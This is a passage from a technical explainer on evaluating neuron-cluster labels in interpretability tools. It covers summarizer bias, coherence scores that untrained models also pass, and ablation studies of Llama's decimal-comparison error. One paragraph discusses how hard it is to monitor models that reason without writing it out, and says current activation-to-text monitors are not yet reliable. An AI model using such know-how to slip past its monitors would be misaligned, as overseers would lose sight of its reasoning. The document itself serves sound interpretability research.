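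A theme can also influence how GPT-4 interprets group members that don't fit it. GPT-4 named one group of 13 proteins "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking", after a process that moves material around inside cells. It noted that two of the proteins, including REN, weren't directly related to this process, and lowered its confidence slightly. But it also suggested that the process might affect REN, a claim the reviewers couldn't verify. They checked 403 sentences from analyses of 20 gene sets and couldn't verify 12% of them, mostly speculation about what genes do.

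### Whose knowledge is in the text

Some methods skip descriptions of single units and have a second language model translate the first model's activations directly into words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the resulting text reveals anything about the first model that isn't already in its input.

The researchers tested two methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts the activations for one token into the second model, usually without training it. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) inserts the activations for all the tokens and trains the second model to answer questions about them. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

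| Average accuracy | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average. A model can match LIT's 64% by reading the question, so that score doesn't show that LIT can extract Llama's knowledge from its activations. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks, so LIT could have been recovering the question and answering it from its own knowledge.

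To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers wrote biographies of invented people and trained only the first model, the one under study, on them. In one version, each person's country and tastes matched what the name suggested, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The second model guessed the original facts more accurately than the shuffled ones the first model had learned. When the people and the facts about them were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

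The opposite test had a similar result. The researchers taught invented facts to the second model and used a first model that had never seen them. A faithful translation should have scored zero, but LIT got 12% to 45% right, depending on the kind of fact, and Patchscopes got 24% to 50%. Each kind of fact had only about ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. But the second model could only have learned the invented answers from its own training.

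These methods read activations, whereas the summarizers in ADAG and in Patel and colleagues' pipeline read descriptions, so the error rates may be quite different. The experiment is still a good template for testing labels. A builder could train Llama on text about invented cities, regions and capitals, then ask it for the capital of the region that contains one of the cities. The summarizer couldn't already know the region, so if a label named it, the name would have to come from the evidence. However, the builder would have to train the model, collect new exemplars and describe the neurons again, and the prompt must not mention the region.

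Newer translation methods build a check into their training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the text contains information about the vector, a requirement that cluster labels don't have to meet. But the training doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the researchers used other methods to check their case studies.

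Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their output (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This gives Anthropic a practical reason to want their activity translated into text. The December post describes such translation as tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do it. But the interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Cluster labels, which this assessment doesn't specifically address, have even less claim to be reliable because most of them have never gone through a comparable test.

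### Limiting what the summarizer adds

The most direct remedy is to withhold the prompt from the summarizer. A builder can have it label each group from the descriptions alone, then again with the prompt, and compare the two labels. If "Texas" appears only in the second, the interface should mark it as an interpretation that depends on the question. The explainer must not see the prompt either, or its descriptions may already contain the answer. Withholding the prompt from the explainer can also save money, because the builder can store and reuse descriptions that don't depend on the prompt, as Monitor does.

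The main drawback of withholding the prompt is that some labels will get worse. The summarizer may be unable to tell whether "capital" refers to a city or to money, or whether to group all the southern states together or keep Texas separate. One compromise is to give it the question but not the predicted answer. Leaving out the answer doesn't help much with a question about Dallas, because the summarizer can infer the answer anyway, but it may help when the model's answer is unusual or wrong.

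A stricter test uses a decoy prompt. The builder gives the summarizer the groups from the Dallas graph but says they came from a question about Tulsa. If the label changes from "Texas" to "Oklahoma", the summarizer took it from the prompt. Patel and colleagues could run this test on their questions about capitals and count how many of the 97 intermediate states and countries GPT-5 mini still names when given the wrong features. Their evaluation already includes part of a simpler comparison. A language model writes a new description of each group from its members' descriptions, and anyone could compare these new descriptions with the names in the graphs.

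The summarizer should also be allowed to write "no common theme". Suppose that 20 of 64 clusters have no real theme. If the summarizer must label every cluster, the user sees 20 meaningless labels. If it labels only 13% of those 20, as GPT-4 did with groups of random genes, the user sees about three. However, it will sometimes leave a real group unlabeled, especially one whose members have a subtle connection or poor descriptions. A builder can estimate both error rates by mixing random groups and groups with a known theme into the ones that need labels.

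To see how much a label depends on chance, the builder can run the summarizer ten times, shuffling the descriptions and leaving one out each time. If the label changes whenever a particular description is missing, it depends too heavily on that neuron. The builder should compare what the labels mean rather than how they are worded, because Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's phrasing could vary considerably while the meaning stayed the same, even at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. Taking ten samples takes ten times as much computation as taking one, but only for the naming step. Agreement among the samples doesn't prove that a label is right, because a summarizer given the Dallas question may write "Texas" all ten times.

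When the samples disagree, the interface can show the rival labels, for example "Texas (6 of 10), American Southwest (3), no common theme (1)". *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* takes a similar approach. It has GPT-4o propose up to five functions for each list of genes and then tests them statistically, because the model's own confidence scores come only from its prompt. But three labels for each of eight clusters give the user 24 phrases to read. The interface can shorten the list by showing alternatives only when they differ in meaning.

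A program can also check whether each important word in a label occurs in any of the group's descriptions. This takes almost no compute and would flag "Texas" in the example about ranching and oil. It would also flag good generalizations, such as "fruit" for a group about apples and pears, so it shouldn't be used to reject labels automatically. The interface could instead show how many descriptions support each flagged word, so a user would see "Texas (named in 0 of 5 descriptions)" before deciding whether to believe it.

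## Why a coherent group can score well and explain little

An automatic method can produce thousands of groups, too many to check by hand. Patel and colleagues therefore score theirs with two tests of whether a language model can match a group to its members. The groups do well on both tests, even on addition problems, where their names explain almost nothing about how the model being studied adds.

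### One trial of each test

Both tests need a description of the group. One language model describes each member, and another combines these descriptions into one. The tests use this combined description instead of the name shown in the graph, so a group can score well even if its name is misleading.

Suppose a group's description is "Texas and its cities". In a feature detection trial, the judge, also a language model, reads this description along with ten descriptions of single features. One of the ten describes a member of the group, such as "Dallas (city)". The other nine describe features from the same graph that aren't in any group, such as "quotation marks" or "raising capital". The judge has to pick the group member, and would be right 10% of the time by guessing.

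In a trial of text detection, the judge reads the group's description and ten passages with the firing tokens highlighted. Five passages strongly activate features in the group, and the other five activate ungrouped features. The judge is told that exactly five belong and picks five. If four of its picks are right, it scores 80%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing.

The judge doesn't receive the user's prompt, the model's answer or the features' attributions, so it would give a group about Texas the same score whether or not the model used Texas to reach its answer.

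### Results on 15 graphs

People had already grouped features by hand for 15 prompts, including "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "3 + 5 =". Patel and colleagues ran their method on the graphs for those prompts, using either all the features or only the most influential ones.

| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
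| Automatic, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The human groups are much smaller than the automatic groups from the full graphs. The top-50 and top-100 versions are closer in size to the human groups, and they still score 14 to 17 points higher on feature detection. On text detection, the human and automatic groups score almost the same.

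The automatic method sorts features by their descriptions, and the feature-detection test rewards groups whose descriptions are alike, so the method's lead on that test doesn't mean its groups are better. A person might group two features because they contribute to the same step of the reasoning, and would lose points if the features' descriptions differed.

The wrong answers in each trial also favour the method when it runs on the full graph. People grouped about 34 features per graph, and the method grouped about 208. If people left out about 550 features, some 170 of these would have a place in one of the method's eight or so groups. The chance that a left-out feature fits any particular group would then be roughly

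(170 / 550) / 8 ≈ 4%

Suppose the judge has to guess whenever a wrong answer fits as well as the right one. The human groups would then lose about 16 points on feature detection, which has nine wrong descriptions, but only about 3 points on text detection, which has five wrong passages. This estimate is crude, but it could explain why people do much worse than the method on feature detection and about as well on text detection.

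Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges. On feature detection, the full automatic groups scored 93.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while the human groups scored 65.7% and 58.3%. On text detection, the human groups were slightly ahead with both judges. The main result therefore doesn't depend on which model is the judge. But GPT-5 mini wrote the feature descriptions in every case, so changing the judge can't reveal a mistake that the descriptions share.

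### Groups for addition problems

Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups were too vague to be informative by running their method on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a language model can add using two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, and the other computes exact single digits. For 114 + 405, the first might give "about 520" and the second a final 9, which together make 519. If the groups were informative, some of them would correspond to these steps.

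The two graphs that the researchers show have groups such as "digit tokens", "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". Neither has a group for carrying, for the size of the sum or for looking up a digit. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text, such as a digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
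| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Feature detection was still 87% on 20 of these graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, "digit tokens" can accurately name features that belong together, but you would already expect a model doing addition to respond to digits.

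Text detection did fall, from 83.2% on the reference graphs to 70% on these. Many of their ungrouped features probably also fire on numbers, so the wrong passages would resemble the right ones. That would lower the score of even an informative group, so the drop doesn't show that the groups were uninformative.

The graphs may also contain less of the mechanism than the researchers expected. The earlier work studied a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma-2-2B may add differently. In both published examples, the graph explains only the first digit of the answer, the 5 in 519 and the 1 in 150. Predicting that digit hardly requires the last digit of the sum, though it does require the rough size. The relevant features may also have been present in groups with names like "digit tokens", since the language model sorted only the names. Whichever explanation is right, a user who saw a score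 of 87% would not have known that the groups explained so little about addition.

### Mistakes that leave the scores unchanged

Feature detection compares a group's description with the descriptions that a language model used to write it. It therefore measures whether the descriptions agree, and they can agree even when they are all wrong. In the earlier example about paint, five neurons fire on any number followed by a unit, but their descriptions are all about cooking. A judge given the label "cooking" and ten descriptions would easily pick "recipe quantities".

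Text detection uses real passages, so it can catch a description that doesn't fit its exemplars. But these passages also activate the features strongly. For the five neurons, they would be recipes, which the judge would also match to "cooking". Correcting every description to "numbers with units" would leave both scores about the same.

| Problem | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
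| One member doesn't belong | Falls | Falls |
| All the descriptions misread their exemplars in the same way | Unchanged | Falls |
| The exemplars show only part of what the units respond to | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The group had no effect on the answer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The label is accurate but obvious | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Arora and colleagues measure the quality of their clusters from attribution profiles, which avoids the problem of shared wording but doesn't test the labels.

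### High scores from an untrained model

Scores for single features have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores would fall if the model had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

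- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained vectors for each token left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so its input contained no information about the text

For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a large Llama model wrote a description of each feature. In the main test, a judge read the description along with passages in which some tokens were marked, and decided whether the feature fired on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is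 0.5.

The trained and random models had similar scores, and the control was close to chance. The appendix gives scores for 16 randomly sampled features from each version of the largest model, which average 0.85 after training and 0.84 before. One feature from a randomized model fires only on the word "vegetables", and its description scored 0.96.

Even a wrong description could get a high score. Another feature from a randomized model was described as "polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.95. In the five passages listed for it, it fires on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French word "découvrir". The judge may have noticed that the same fragment was marked repeatedly, without needing the description.

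Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely each feature's activations spread across tokens. The measure is zero for a feature that fires on only one token. In the appendix, all six features from the last three sampled layers of the trained model are above 0.4, while none from the untrained model is above 0.16. One of the trained model's features, for words about death and mourning, is more abstract than a feature for a single word, but it scored 0.87, lower than "vegetables".

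This supports the most common reply to the paper. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argues that single-token features explain the similar scores, because "fires on this word" is the easiest kind of description to test. The discussion also cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a small model with random weights. The experiment produced many single-token features, but the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. On this view, the scores are flawed, and the features of trained models may still be much better.

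*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that automatic interpretability scores have also done poorly at telling autoencoder designs apart. Some of its other tests use labelled data. One of these, sparse probing, checks whether a few features can identify a known concept, such as a person's profession.

Tests with labelled data have limits too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. When each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, the interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Sparse probing scores barely changed either. Interpretability was much worse in a harsher version that fixed each feature's firing pattern at random, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They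 present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### What follows for clusters

Heap and colleagues tested single features, so they didn't show that clusters from an untrained model would score well, but such clusters could. Suppose a prompt mentions vegetables, soup and bread, and an untrained model has a single-token feature for each word. A language model would describe the three features correctly and group them under "food". A judge could then match the label to its members, although the untrained model has learned nothing about food. The group would only reflect words in the prompt, like most of the groups for addition problems.

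Even a label that isn't in the prompt could arise this way. Many passages containing "Dallas" also mention Texas, so an explainer might describe a feature for that one token as "Dallas, Texas". The summarizer could then name a group "Texas" even if the model being studied has learned no geography, because the knowledge would come from the passages and the language models that read them.

The clusters found in trained models may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But their result means that a builder can't use a high score as evidence of learned computation without knowing what score an untrained model would get.

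### What the scores are good for

A group scores low when a judge can't find its members. The group may be a mixture, its description may be poor, or the wrong answers may fit just as well. A builder can use the scores to find such groups and to notice when a change to the instructions makes the grouping worse. An interface should show each group's score, because an average can hide a few low ones.

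Small differences, such as the 1.1 points that Patel and colleagues' final clean-up pass added to both scores, need more care. They ran every trial with five random seeds to steady the estimates but don't report how much the scores varied. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that several standard measures for autoencoders vary considerably when the same test is repeated on the same autoencoder. Builders should therefore publish the spread over repeated runs along with the average.

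Patel and colleagues' random groups are a good first baseline because they show how well a judge can do when a group's members have nothing in common. These groups scored 22.1% on feature detection, about twice the rate for guessing, perhaps because a description can list a few unrelated members. To prevent this, a builder can write the group's description without one member, then test the description on that member. The test passages should also be new and include some that activate the features only moderately.

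Random groups are easy to beat, so a second baseline should use groups that are coherent but trivial. A program could group features by the token on which they fire most often and use that token as the label. For an addition problem, this would give groups such as "4" and "+". If these groups also scored about 87%, the method's score would not be evidence that it had found anything deeper.

The wrong answers should also be harder to rule out. A judge can easily tell "Texas and its cities" from "quotation marks", but a user may need to know whether the group concerns Texas specifically or southern states in general. Taking the wrong answers from neighbouring groups would test this. The score would probably fall, but it would better measure whether the label is specific enough.

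Another comparison is to test the cluster without its label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, adapts existing tests to work without a written description, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether a score reflects the description or the feature. For a cluster, the judge could read a few of its passages and then pick out others that belong to it. If the judge did as well this way as with the label, the cluster would be coherent, but the label would add nothing to what a reader could learn from the passages.

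If the units are learned features, a builder can also check whether they reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high scores for features from a GPT-2 model with random weights, but those features didn't reappear. In the main experiment, which used the trained model, about 45% of features reappeared almost every time and 8% almost never did. Neurons don't need this check because they are part of the model, but a builder can still test whether clusters of neurons persist when the prompt changes slightly.

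Researchers should also report coherence scores alongside results on a task whose mechanism they already know, such as the addition problems. Feature detection was high on those problems, and only the count of named mechanisms showed how little the groups explained.

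## Switching off a theme's neurons: the 9.8 and 9.11 example

Ablation can show whether a theme affected the answer, which coherence scores can't. Transluce tried it on Monitor's best-known example, Llama's mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.8, to test whether Llama treats the numbers as Bible verses or dates and picks the later one.

### The experiment

Llama normally answered 55% of Transluce's 1,280 comparison questions correctly. In each condition, the researchers set 500 of Llama's MLP neurons (about 0.1%) to zero and asked the questions again.

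| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Themes from the linter | 55–76% |
| Bible verses (the best single theme) | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% in the figure, 77% in the text |

With 1,280 independent questions, the standard error of the baseline is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,280) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

Switching off the random sets therefore had no clear effect, while switching off the Bible neurons raised accuracy by about 15 standard errors. Luck is not a plausible explanation for that rise, even though questions with similar numbers aren't fully independent. If the 1,280 questions counted as only 100 independent ones, the standard error would be 5 points, and the 21-point rise would still be about four standard errors.

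If the combined set's accuracy is 77%, it is no better than Bible verses alone, and if it is 79%, the other themes may add a little. Either way, more than a fifth of the answers are still wrong, so these themes explain at most part of the problem.

Another theme, "climbing", fired often on these questions, but removing its neurons had little effect. Someone who ranked the themes by how often they fired might have concluded that the climbing neurons caused the mistake.

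### Testing a phrase instead of a cluster

Transluce searched the stored descriptions for a phrase and switched off the 500 neurons that matched it best, instead of the cluster shown on the screen. A cluster in Monitor can have as few as three neurons, so a user may never have seen most of the 500. The experiment shows that neurons with Bible-like descriptions affect these comparisons, but not that the few neurons in the Bible cluster caused the wrong answer. The others could have caused it, so a test of the cluster would need to switch off only the neurons in it.

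Taking 500 neurons for every theme also makes the themes harder to compare. About 0.4% of the descriptions concern the Bible, enough to supply 500 good matches. If far fewer concern climbing, its 500 best matches might include neurons for mountains, ladders and sports. Climbing's small effect could then be partly due to the inclusion of neurons that aren't about climbing. A builder can check for this by reading a sample of the descriptions near the bottom of each list.

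### Other explanations for the improvement

Alternatively, Llama may have too much irrelevant activity on these questions, so that removing almost any large group of active neurons would help. The random sets are a weak control for this because most of their neurons are barely active on a given question. Removing neurons also often has little effect. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that removing about 400 neurons from one layer of an older model usually left its error rate unchanged.

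The climbing result counts against this explanation, but it covers only one theme, and neurons that fire often may still fire weakly. A better control would use many sets of neurons for unrelated subjects, matched to the Bible set by layer and by total activation on the same questions. If 99 such sets averaged 56% and none came near 76%, general quieting would no longer be a plausible alternative explanation.

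The neurons may also be polysemantic, which would fit Choi and colleagues' trouble with "bible" neurons that were active on unrelated text. A neuron could respond to scripture and to something else that interferes with decimals. Setting it to zero removes both roles, including any separate meaning of its negative activations. To test which role matters, a builder can run the 500 neurons on varied text and identify those that are active only on scripture. If the Bible explanation is right, setting only these neurons to zero should still improve the answers. If the improvement comes instead from zeroing an equal number of the less selective neurons, their other roles are probably responsible.

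A third possibility is that the "Bible" neurons are mislabeled and respond to a number format that verse numbers share with decimals and software versions. Such neurons could make Llama treat the digits after the point as a whole number.

As a control, the builder can test the neurons on scripture without numbers, such as "The Lord is my shepherd", and on numbers without scripture, such as "Install version 4.12". The builder then switches off the neurons that respond to scripture and those that respond to numbers in separate runs. If the model compares 9.8 and 9.11 better only when the second group is off, the number format explains the error better than the Bible does.

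The choice of questions can help too, because the explanations predict different mistakes:

| Numbers compared | Bible verses | American dates | Whole numbers after the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| 9.8 and 9.45 | Mistake | No mistake | Mistake |
| 9.8 and 9.350 | No mistake | No mistake | Mistake |

September has no 45th day, and no chapter of the Bible has 350 verses. If Llama is equally bad at all three kinds of comparison, and switching off the Bible neurons helps equally with all three, the neurons probably have more to do with number format than with verses.

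The result could also be overfitted to the examples the researchers used to find the themes. Choosing the best of several themes raises its score slightly by luck, but if ten themes had no effect, the best would typically beat the baseline by only about 2 points. A more serious concern is that switching off the neurons might help only with the numbers or wording used to find the themes. Researchers can check this by choosing the neurons on one set of questions and testing them on another with new numbers and wording. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) uses this kind of split in a study of sign errors in mathematics. In one model, Qwen, switching off all the attention in a late layer fixed none of the 44 errors used for discovery and none of the 147 held back for testing.

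Finally, removing the neurons might change which answers Llama favors without making it better at comparing decimals. If it starts to choose the number with fewer digits, it will get 9.8 and 9.11 right but may get 9.8 and 9.85 wrong, and total accuracy will depend on how many questions of each kind are in the test. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which changing the scale of a model's internal signals affected lists with even and odd numbers of items differently. A builder should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer decimal is larger and pairs in which it is smaller.

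### Later evidence about these mistakes

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied the same question in the same model. Llama answered incorrectly when the question came in a chat or after "Q:", but correctly in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". The numbers could be verses or dates in every format, so the Bible-verse explanation would also have to account for why only some formats lead Llama to treat them as verses.

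Sandoval corrected the answer by copying the output of the attention block in layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one. Copying the output of that layer's MLP did not work. This suggests that the MLP neurons are only part of the explanation. It is consistent with Transluce's result, because Transluce removed neurons from across the model, and some of them could influence attention in layer 10.

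Llama's answers to other comparisons fit the Bible story less well. In the "Q:" format it was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25, although the smaller number in each pair would be the later verse. The theory that Llama treats the digits after the point as whole numbers also wrongly predicts mistakes on these pairs. Besides 9.8 and 9.11, the only pair it got wrong was 10.9 and 10.11, and the attention repair didn't fix that mistake. Both failures involve ".11", so the mistake may be specific to those digits. But Llama's 55% accuracy in Transluce's test suggests a much wider problem, and five pairs are too few to tell.

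Sandoval's paper also has problems. It reports 1,000 trials per format at temperature 0, where Llama always picks its most likely token, so repeating the same prompt provides almost no new evidence. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 attention heads, but the main result is that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. An appendix gives the "Q:" prompt as the one that works, the reverse of the main text. Others can easily check the differences between formats, but the detailed mechanism needs replication.

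*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives the format explanation some support. The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to read numbers from the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B, a closely related model. The probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time, but recovered its value directly less than 1% of the time. When the researchers altered the part of a vector that represented one digit, the model's output changed to exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The model therefore uses these digits, perhaps along with other information about the number.

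Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers. For decimals, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the model compares the last tokens, such as "11" and "9" in 9.11 and 9.9. This would explain the mistake without involving the Bible, but the review doesn't test the idea by intervention. The idea also doesn't explain why Llama got 8.7 and 8.12 right in Sandoval's test.

A model may also compare two numbers correctly internally and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models' answers were 50–70% accurate, but probes read the correct comparison from the models' internal vectors much more reliably. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* describes a similar problem in a small Gemma model, where the correct answer was readable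 80–90% of the time shortly before the last layer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces a counting error to an MLP block that responds to the prompt's format and replaces a correct count with a wrong one.

Llama may have a similar problem with decimals. If so, removing neurons that interfere with the correct answer would help whether they represent verses, dates or something with no simple name. None of these studies repeats Transluce's experiment with better controls, so the Bible explanation remains possible. But the jump from 55% to 76% is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because most of the alternatives could produce the same jump.

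Newer models make this mistake less often. In Opper's small poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, all four models answered correctly, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The example is still useful for testing interpretability tools because anyone can run the older Llama.

### What setting a neuron to zero does

Zero isn't necessarily a neuron's normal resting value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare neurons on pairs of true and false statements. They measure how far an intervention moves a neuron from its value on one statement towards its value on the other:

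dose = 2 × (m − v) / (b − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the current statement, b is its activation on the partner statement, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the value the researchers set. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes beyond the value for the false statement. If the activations are 1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 0. Setting 500 neurons to zero therefore changes some of them much more than others, relative to their normal range. In a second run, each neuron can instead be set to its value on a similar question that Llama answers correctly.

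Other neurons can also hide the effect of an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that receive signals from the neurons most responsible for a true-or-false answer, and found that 52 tend to counteract those neurons. When the researchers weaken the main signal, these units counteract it less, so the answer changes less than it otherwise would. The small effect of ablating the climbing neurons is therefore only weak evidence that they are unimportant.

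A study of addition gives an example of stronger evidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base version of Llama by what they write to the model's internal vector, without relying on descriptions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that setting these neurons to zero lowers accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer leaves accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons are therefore important to addition and nearly sufficient for that layer's contribution to it. They also mattered when the researchers reworded the problems.

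### Nicholas Carlini and the letters in "berry"

In another of Monitor's examples, Llama was asked about Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher. Llama responded that it didn't know who he was, but neurons described as related to cybersecurity were active. Llama may have contained some information about Carlini that its answer left out. Or the neurons may respond to many unfamiliar names, or to names that resemble those of programmers.

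A user can test this with made-up names, such as "Nicholas Carlotti" and "Martin Carlini", and with real but obscure people from other fields. If cybersecurity also appears for the made-up names and for a little-known botanist, its appearance for Carlini isn't evidence of knowledge about him. The evidence would be stronger if the neurons matched the right field for most of the obscure people, even when Llama responds that it doesn't know them.

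Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used similar comparisons to find features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They counted a person, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then checked the features on songs released after the models' training data ended. In Llama, the feature for unfamiliar names fired on 76% of these songs, and the feature for familiar names on 13.4%. This kind of check measures whether Llama recognizes a name, which a cybersecurity theme alone does not show.

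Even if a model recognizes a name, it may know little about the person. Anthropic's researchers report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he hadn't written. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. When the researchers amplified such features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. So if amplifying the cybersecurity neurons got Llama to describe Carlini, that would be weak evidence unless the same treatment failed on made-up names.

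The "berry" example, from the comment under Transluce's founding letter, includes an intervention but almost no controls. Suppressing the rupee neurons corrected Llama's answer to one question, but that result doesn't show that the same change would improve its counting.

The commenter had been trying to fix letter-counting errors for some time with other tools, and people are more likely to report a success than a failure. If suppressing any active cluster had a 20% chance of correcting a particular answer, someone who tried five clusters would have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the results are independent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the comment doesn't say how many clusters the commenter tried.

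The user can easily test the rupee explanation without changing any neurons by asking how many times "the letter r" appears in "berry", which avoids the ambiguous "rs". If Llama still answers zero, rupees are probably not the main problem. With the neurons suppressed, the user can also ask about "river", "error" and "banana". If the model answers two every time, it hasn't learned to count better, even though two is correct for "berry" and "river".

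Success on one word is poor evidence of success on others, even in much stronger models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the leading models of late 2025 could count the rs in "strawberry" when asked directly, but that misspelled or invented words could still confuse them.

### How to run the test

The following procedure tests whether a cluster's neurons affect an answer and whether the cluster's label describes why. It uses the Bible example but also applies to other themes.

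1. Write down the explanation and at least one rival before changing any neurons, along with a result that would separate them. For the Bible story, this could be the difference between comparisons with 9.11 and with 9.350.

2. Write two sets of questions, one for choosing neurons and one for the final test. Use different numbers and wording in each, put the correct answer first in half of the questions, and include questions that Llama already gets right. At temperature 0, ask each question only once.

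3. Save two lists of neurons: the members of the cluster on the screen, and a larger set that matches its label. Test them separately. Do not change either list after seeing the final results.

4. Prepare the controls. Besides random neurons, use sets on unrelated subjects that match each list in size, layer and total activation on these questions. Make at least 99 sets if the computing budget allows.

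5. Set the neurons to zero at every token except the first, as the researchers did in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026). Many attention heads rely on the first token as a default place to look, so changing it can disrupt the whole model. Repeat the test with values from similar questions that Llama answers correctly.

6. Record each answer before and after the change, and count nonsense separately from wrong answers. A rise of 21 points on 1,280 questions is a net gain of about 269 correct answers. This could mean 269 corrections and no new mistakes, or 400 corrections and 131 new mistakes, which would be a much less precise repair.

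7. Compare the gain with the gains from the matched control sets. If several of them do as well, the theme is not special. If none does, the neurons probably matter to these questions, but the label may still be wrong.

8. Test the label by dividing the neurons according to what they respond to on new text. For the Bible set, remove the neurons for scripture and the neurons for number formats separately, using the same number of each. Keep "Bible verses" as the explanation only if the scripture neurons produce the gain.

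9. Run the changed model on unrelated tasks, such as addition and questions about the Bible. Large losses on many of them would mean that the change is too broad to be a useful repair, even if it improves the comparisons.

10. If nothing changes, try other values and larger groups before ruling the theme out, because other neurons may compensate for the missing ones. Report every group and value tried, including those that had no effect.

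## Comparing cluster labels with the effects of steering

Turning a cluster label into a prediction makes it easier to check. If a cluster labeled "Texas" helps a model answer "Austin", setting the cluster's neurons to zero should make that answer less likely, and doubling their activations should make it more likely. Researchers have published steering results for more than a hundred labeled clusters. The predictions mostly hold for questions about capital cities, but they often fail for a prompt about medication and for a simple sum.

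### Why test both directions

Zeroing and doubling change a neuron's activation by the same amount in opposite directions. Let y be the outcome of interest, such as the logit of an answer, and let a multiplier scale every neuron in the cluster, with 1 as its normal value. Then

effect of zeroing ≈ −y′ + ½y″

effect of doubling ≈ y′ + ½y″

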